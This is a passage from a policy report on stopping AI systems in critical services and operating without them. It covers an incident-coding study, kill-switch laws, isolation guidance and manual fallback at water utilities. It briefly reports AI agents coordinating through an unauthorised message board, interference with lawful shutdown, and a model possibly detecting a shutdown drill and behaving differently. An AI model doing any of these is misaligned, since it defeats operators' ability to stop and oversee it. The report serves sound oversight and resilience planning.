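| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

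The 80 percent figure includes systems that were withdrawn after the harm was over, because Perez did not count those withdrawals as stops. It is therefore not the share of harmful systems that stayed in service. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping centre hit a small child and continued its patrol. The centre took its robots out of use within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. The database collects things that went wrong, so systems stopped in time are less likely to appear in it. It also defines AI broadly enough to include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although MCAS, the flight-control software involved, followed fixed rules.

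In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 were coded as lacking the legal authority for it and 126 as lacking the technology. For physical harm the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 51 of 64 cases. This result is more relevant to vital services but still a poor guide to them, because 18 of the 51 cases involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles.

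The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80 percent to 41 percent. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, which lowered the legal share to 68 percent.

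The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and on whether a stop was possible in 60 percent. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, especially when most incidents have the same answer. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.46 on what had stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement. They scored only 0.32 on whether a stop was possible. The total of 972 is therefore more reliable than the split into 340 and 632.

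Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had registered before applying them to the full set. Where no other rule applied, he chose the answer that weakened his own argument. If he had decided those cases the other way, the share without a stop would have been about 86 percent.

The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had deliberately chosen difficult and serious cases, so the error rate across all 1,213 incidents may be lower than one in five. A random sample would have given a better estimate.

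## Laws and official guidance on running without AI

Some rules ban the use of AI in a decision, some require that a person or a regulator can stop it, and some require a service to keep running after losing it. The bans cover little beyond nuclear weapons and parts of health care. The requirements that someone can stop AI are recent and mostly untried. Most of the binding rules on keeping a service running are older than today's AI models and deal with the loss of computers or control rooms in general.

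### Keeping AI out of a decision

The best-known exclusion concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar promises. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress adopted a similar principle as a statement of US policy. None of these commitments is backed by inspections or penalties.

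They also allow AI in the work that leads up to the decision. The American promise requires only that a person take part in preparing the president's information, so AI may still sort the radar and satellite data. A president with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack could do little to check the result.

The binding bans are narrower. A Texas law, which Perez quotes, bars companies that review whether a treatment is medically necessary from using an automated system "wholly or partly" to refuse it. The law took effect in September 2025, and the state's insurance commissioner may audit the companies. It covers only refusals, so a program may still help to approve a treatment, much as the Illinois rule lets equipment shut down a water treatment process but not restart it. The ban is hard to enforce in borderline cases. If a doctor reads an AI summary of the case before refusing, an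 auditor may not be able to tell how much the summary influenced the decision. Illinois has also barred AI from conducting psychotherapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

No comparable ban seems to cover water, power, rail or air traffic. The EU's AI Act sets strict conditions for AI in such services, but Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it does not prohibit running them fully automatically. CISA and its partners advise keeping language models out of safety decisions, but their advice is not binding.

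### Who can stop a running system

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

The count somewhat understates the existing law. Thirteen of the forty laws are American state laws on companion chatbots, which closely resemble one another and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one law raises the share with a stop requirement from 18 to 25 percent. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, must suspend, cancel or restrict its authorisation for a self-driving vehicle that is unsafe to operate. Aviation regulators also grounded the 737 MAX without needing an AI law.

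Most of the seven would still be little use at a waterworks. California's law makes a company revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and chatbots that imitate people. Only three of the laws provide for stopping an AI system while it runs, and a fourth would follow if the US Congress passed a bill now before it:

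| Law | Who can stop the system | What justifies a stop | In force | Who checks that the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person the user assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement | From December 2027 for infrastructure | The provider, before sale |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Its developer, provider or user, at the request of a central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Since 2020 | Nobody named |
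| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Its developer or provider, or a state agency by order | A serious incident | Since March 2026 | Nobody named |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Its developer, also by government order | A "covered incident" | Not passed | The government, after each order |

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must include a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The person overseeing the system at the utility may use the button, but public authorities may not. A utility that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority. This duty is hard to fulfil because the utility usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions.

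These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Even then, a provider of AI for infrastructure may assess its own compliance before putting the system on the market.

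The Act doesn't define a safe state. At the waterworks, a closed chlorine valve and a full storage tank might count as one, even if nobody were ready to dose by hand when the tank ran low.

South Korea's provision gives officials more formal power. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask for a shutdown that the system cannot perform. Perez also doubts that a power shared by so many agencies, with no organisation set up to use it, could work in an emergency. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

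Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident, and state agencies may order a suspension themselves. Systems already in use when the law took effect have a year to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. A hospital's existing AI therefore has until September 2027 to comply, but the authorities may suspend it before then if they find a risk of serious harm.

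### The American kill-switch bill

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill, which has not passed, would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

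The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a covered incident. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Officials would have to verify that the company had complied, and disobeying an order could cost it $20 million a day. The definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether a similar incident would count.

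Moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model is only a minor part of the bill. When writing the general rule on shutdowns, the secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to do this, but could decide against it. It is not among the actions listed for an emergency order, but the list isn't exhaustive. The secretary might therefore still be able to order a move to a backup, though the order would achieve little if the developer had not prepared one.

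California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither state gives officials the power to interrupt a model. The 2025 federal rule on high-impact AI can make an agency stop using its own systems, but it doesn't extend that power to anyone else's. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

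None of the three laws in the table requires staff to rehearse stopping the system while it is working. An opinion piece, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, proposes a "stand-down drill" to fill this gap. An organisation would tell its AI agents to stop, then check that they had lost access to its systems and were no longer doing anything. The agents would not get access to real systems until they had passed. The drill would have to include all the agents working together, because the agents in the Hugging Face case communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Passing would still be limited evidence that the agents would stop in service, since a model may detect the drill and behave differently.

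### Duties to keep a service running

The EU AI Act's rules on backup are much weaker than its rules on stopping an AI system. Article 15 requires high-risk AI to be robust but makes redundancy optional. Providers "may" use it, and it "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. These plans concern the AI system itself, so a second copy of the model could qualify, even though a utility that suspended the model would have to suspend the copy too.

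Perez found no continuity law that requires hospitals, power companies or banks to be able to deliver their services without AI. The American rule on health records comes close, because it has long required an emergency plan for when computers fail. But that plan has to keep patients' information secure, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to treat many patients.

Pipelines have a stricter rule, which Perez doesn't discuss. Since 2012, American pipeline companies with control rooms have had to run a yearly test of their communication plan for safe manual operation. The plan covers how staff would reach and instruct one another, so a company can pass the test without running any of the pipeline by hand. The rule applies to any loss of the control system, which would include the loss of an AI model inside it.

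The federal pipeline regulator enforces this rule. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office network of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution. The US East Coast had fuel shortages for about a week. A year later, the regulator proposed a penalty of almost $1 million, arguing that poor preparation for manual shutdown and restart had made the disruption worse. Its inspectors had examined Colonial's control-room procedures in 2020, but the inspection did not lead to better preparation before the attack.

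The original version of Montana's Right to Compute Act would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control. They would also have had to test a plan for running without it every year. Legislators removed those requirements before the governor signed the bill in April 2025. The final law requires only a risk-management policy that takes recognised standards into account, and the user may write it after the AI is in service. A 2024 California law requires the state's emergency office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, but does not require any operator to prepare a fallback.

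The strictest backup requirement may be the one British regulators imposed on the Hinkley Point C reactors, but it covers ordinary software. For AI in industrial equipment, the most direct request for a fallback is still the voluntary 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners.

### Running in isolation for months

The most demanding official advice on manual operation is a response to cyberattacks. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published *CI Fortify*. The agency asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital control systems from all other networks for three months while still delivering essential services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely.

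CISA released an American version on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA asks operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practice replacing systems or switching to manual control. It tells them to assume that in a conflict, telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and intruders will already have some access to control systems. It also says each operator should identify its critical customers, such as nearby military bases, and decide how much service they need. Giving some customers priority is harder for water utilities than for electricity companies. CISA's acting director acknowledged that water systems, unlike power systems, are not designed to supply one customer while cutting off another.

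*CI Fortify* is not about AI, but isolation would still take some AI systems out of use. If the waterworks' dosing model runs on a supplier's servers, the utility loses access to it as soon as it disconnects. If the model runs on a computer inside the plant, it keeps working but loses outside data, such as weather forecasts, and the supplier can't correct it remotely. Its doses could then become less suitable over three months with no warning from the supplier. The Australian agency expects staff to take over most automated tasks that cross the boundary between the isolated systems and other networks.

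*CI Fortify* is not binding in either country. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the American guidance to become a baseline that is hard to ignore after an incident (*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*). That seems plausible, because a regulator or court could ask why a utility had not followed it. However, law firms have an interest in making such guidance sound important.

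CISA has begun assessing how well volunteers could operate in isolation, but only as a pilot. The regional offices that will do much of this work have lost many staff. CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency, and the regional teams are a high priority.

Most operators will therefore have to test themselves. In July 2026, CISA, the Australian agency and other partners published more detailed instructions, which WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* recommends to water utilities. A utility can isolate itself in stages, for example by blocking remote staff first, then the office network, then every outside connection. It should also test isolating all its vital systems at once, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on another. WaterISAC adds that utilities should keep a printed copy of the plan.

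### The cost to small operators

Isolation is hard to staff for a utility that relies on remote monitoring and outside suppliers. If a small waterworks has four people who can run the plant, keeping one of them there at all times for three months would require each to work 42 hours a week, with no time off for holidays or illness. The Australian agency acknowledges that staffing may at first prevent some operators from isolating completely.

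Peterson (2024), in *Water Hysteria and Reality*, argues that almost all of the smallest water utilities in the United States use automation for efficiency and could run by hand if necessary. Of the country's roughly 52,000 drinking-water systems, 42,000 serve fewer than 3,300 people. A village with a large tank may need to treat water for only eight hours a day, or 56 hours of work a week. Peterson advises small utilities not to become dependent on automation, because they probably couldn't afford the security they would then need. A utility that follows this advice gives up only the savings that more automation would have brought.

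A utility can easily check whether it can still run by hand by trying it for a day, but no federal rule requires most small utilities to show that they can. The federal requirement to assess risks and certify an emergency plan applies only to utilities that serve more than 3,300 people, so about four-fifths of utilities are exempt.

BlackBerry's *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend* argues that even an isolated utility has to order chemicals, send samples to a laboratory and pay its staff, and that a small team whose members can't reach one another may fail even if it has practised manual operation. BlackBerry sells products for emergency communication, but the point is sound. The waterworks in the earlier example uses 800 grams of chlorine an hour, or about 1.7 tonnes in three months. If it couldn't reach suppliers for that long, it would need that much in storage, and chlorine stored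 as liquid bleach loses strength over time. Laboratory samples and payroll are easier to handle, because staff can still drive to a laboratory or use a separate office computer while the control system is isolated.

One way to limit the cost is to start where a failure would do the most harm. Corman (2026) told a US House committee about UnDisruptable27, his project to find affordable ways to protect the most important water utilities and their most important customers before a possible conflict in 2027. He also warned that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. No maker of industrial control systems was in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model. If attackers find flaws in a controller before its maker does, a utility that can run without the controller has some protection while it waits for a fix.

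### An intruder who is already inside

Disconnecting a control system keeps new intruders out but does not remove code that an earlier intruder left behind. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, raises this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Attackers often enter through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before a crisis, so he argues that isolation must be combined with controls inside the network, which his company sells.

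The Australian agency anticipated the problem, so it asks operators to be able to rebuild their systems. It advises them to keep tested copies of their software and settings offline, and spare equipment close to where they would need it.

Rebuilding works only if the backups are clean. Suppose an intruder plants code in the chlorine controller in March, set to act in July. If the utility isolates the plant in June, the code still runs because it needs no outside connection. If the utility keeps only the last eight weeks of backups, they all contain the code. A backup from January would be clean but would lack any later changes to the settings. Until engineers rebuild and check the controller, someone has to dose the water by hand. Manual operation is therefore the part of *CI Fortify* that helps most against an intruder already inside, provided that staff use instruments the intruder could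 not alter.

Isolation also creates risks. Staff can't easily install security updates, outside specialists can't watch for trouble, and people start carrying files on memory sticks, which may be infected. So the waterworks should stay isolated only as long as the threat requires.

### A stop order that does the damage

A government order to shut down a dangerous model could harm every service that relies on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, but the harm matters more in hospitals and emergency services. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that the notice could be short.

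The AI Kill Switch Act would require an order to be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could cut off one group of users instead of shutting the model down. When writing the general rule, the secretary would have to consider slower or partial measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. S.B. 1047 would also have required developers to consider that risk.

The protections are weakest in an emergency. The bill requires infrastructure to be considered in the general rule but does not repeat that requirement for individual orders. A developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has five days to answer, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The developer must notify users "to the extent practicable", but only after receiving the order, so users might get little or no warning.

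Having the services prepare in advance would be better than requiring a longer warning, which would leave a dangerous model running. The bill doesn't require the services to prepare, but Perez's proposed duty to sustain a minimum service would. He would also have the supervising authority plan how to keep working without the AI system it may have to shut down.
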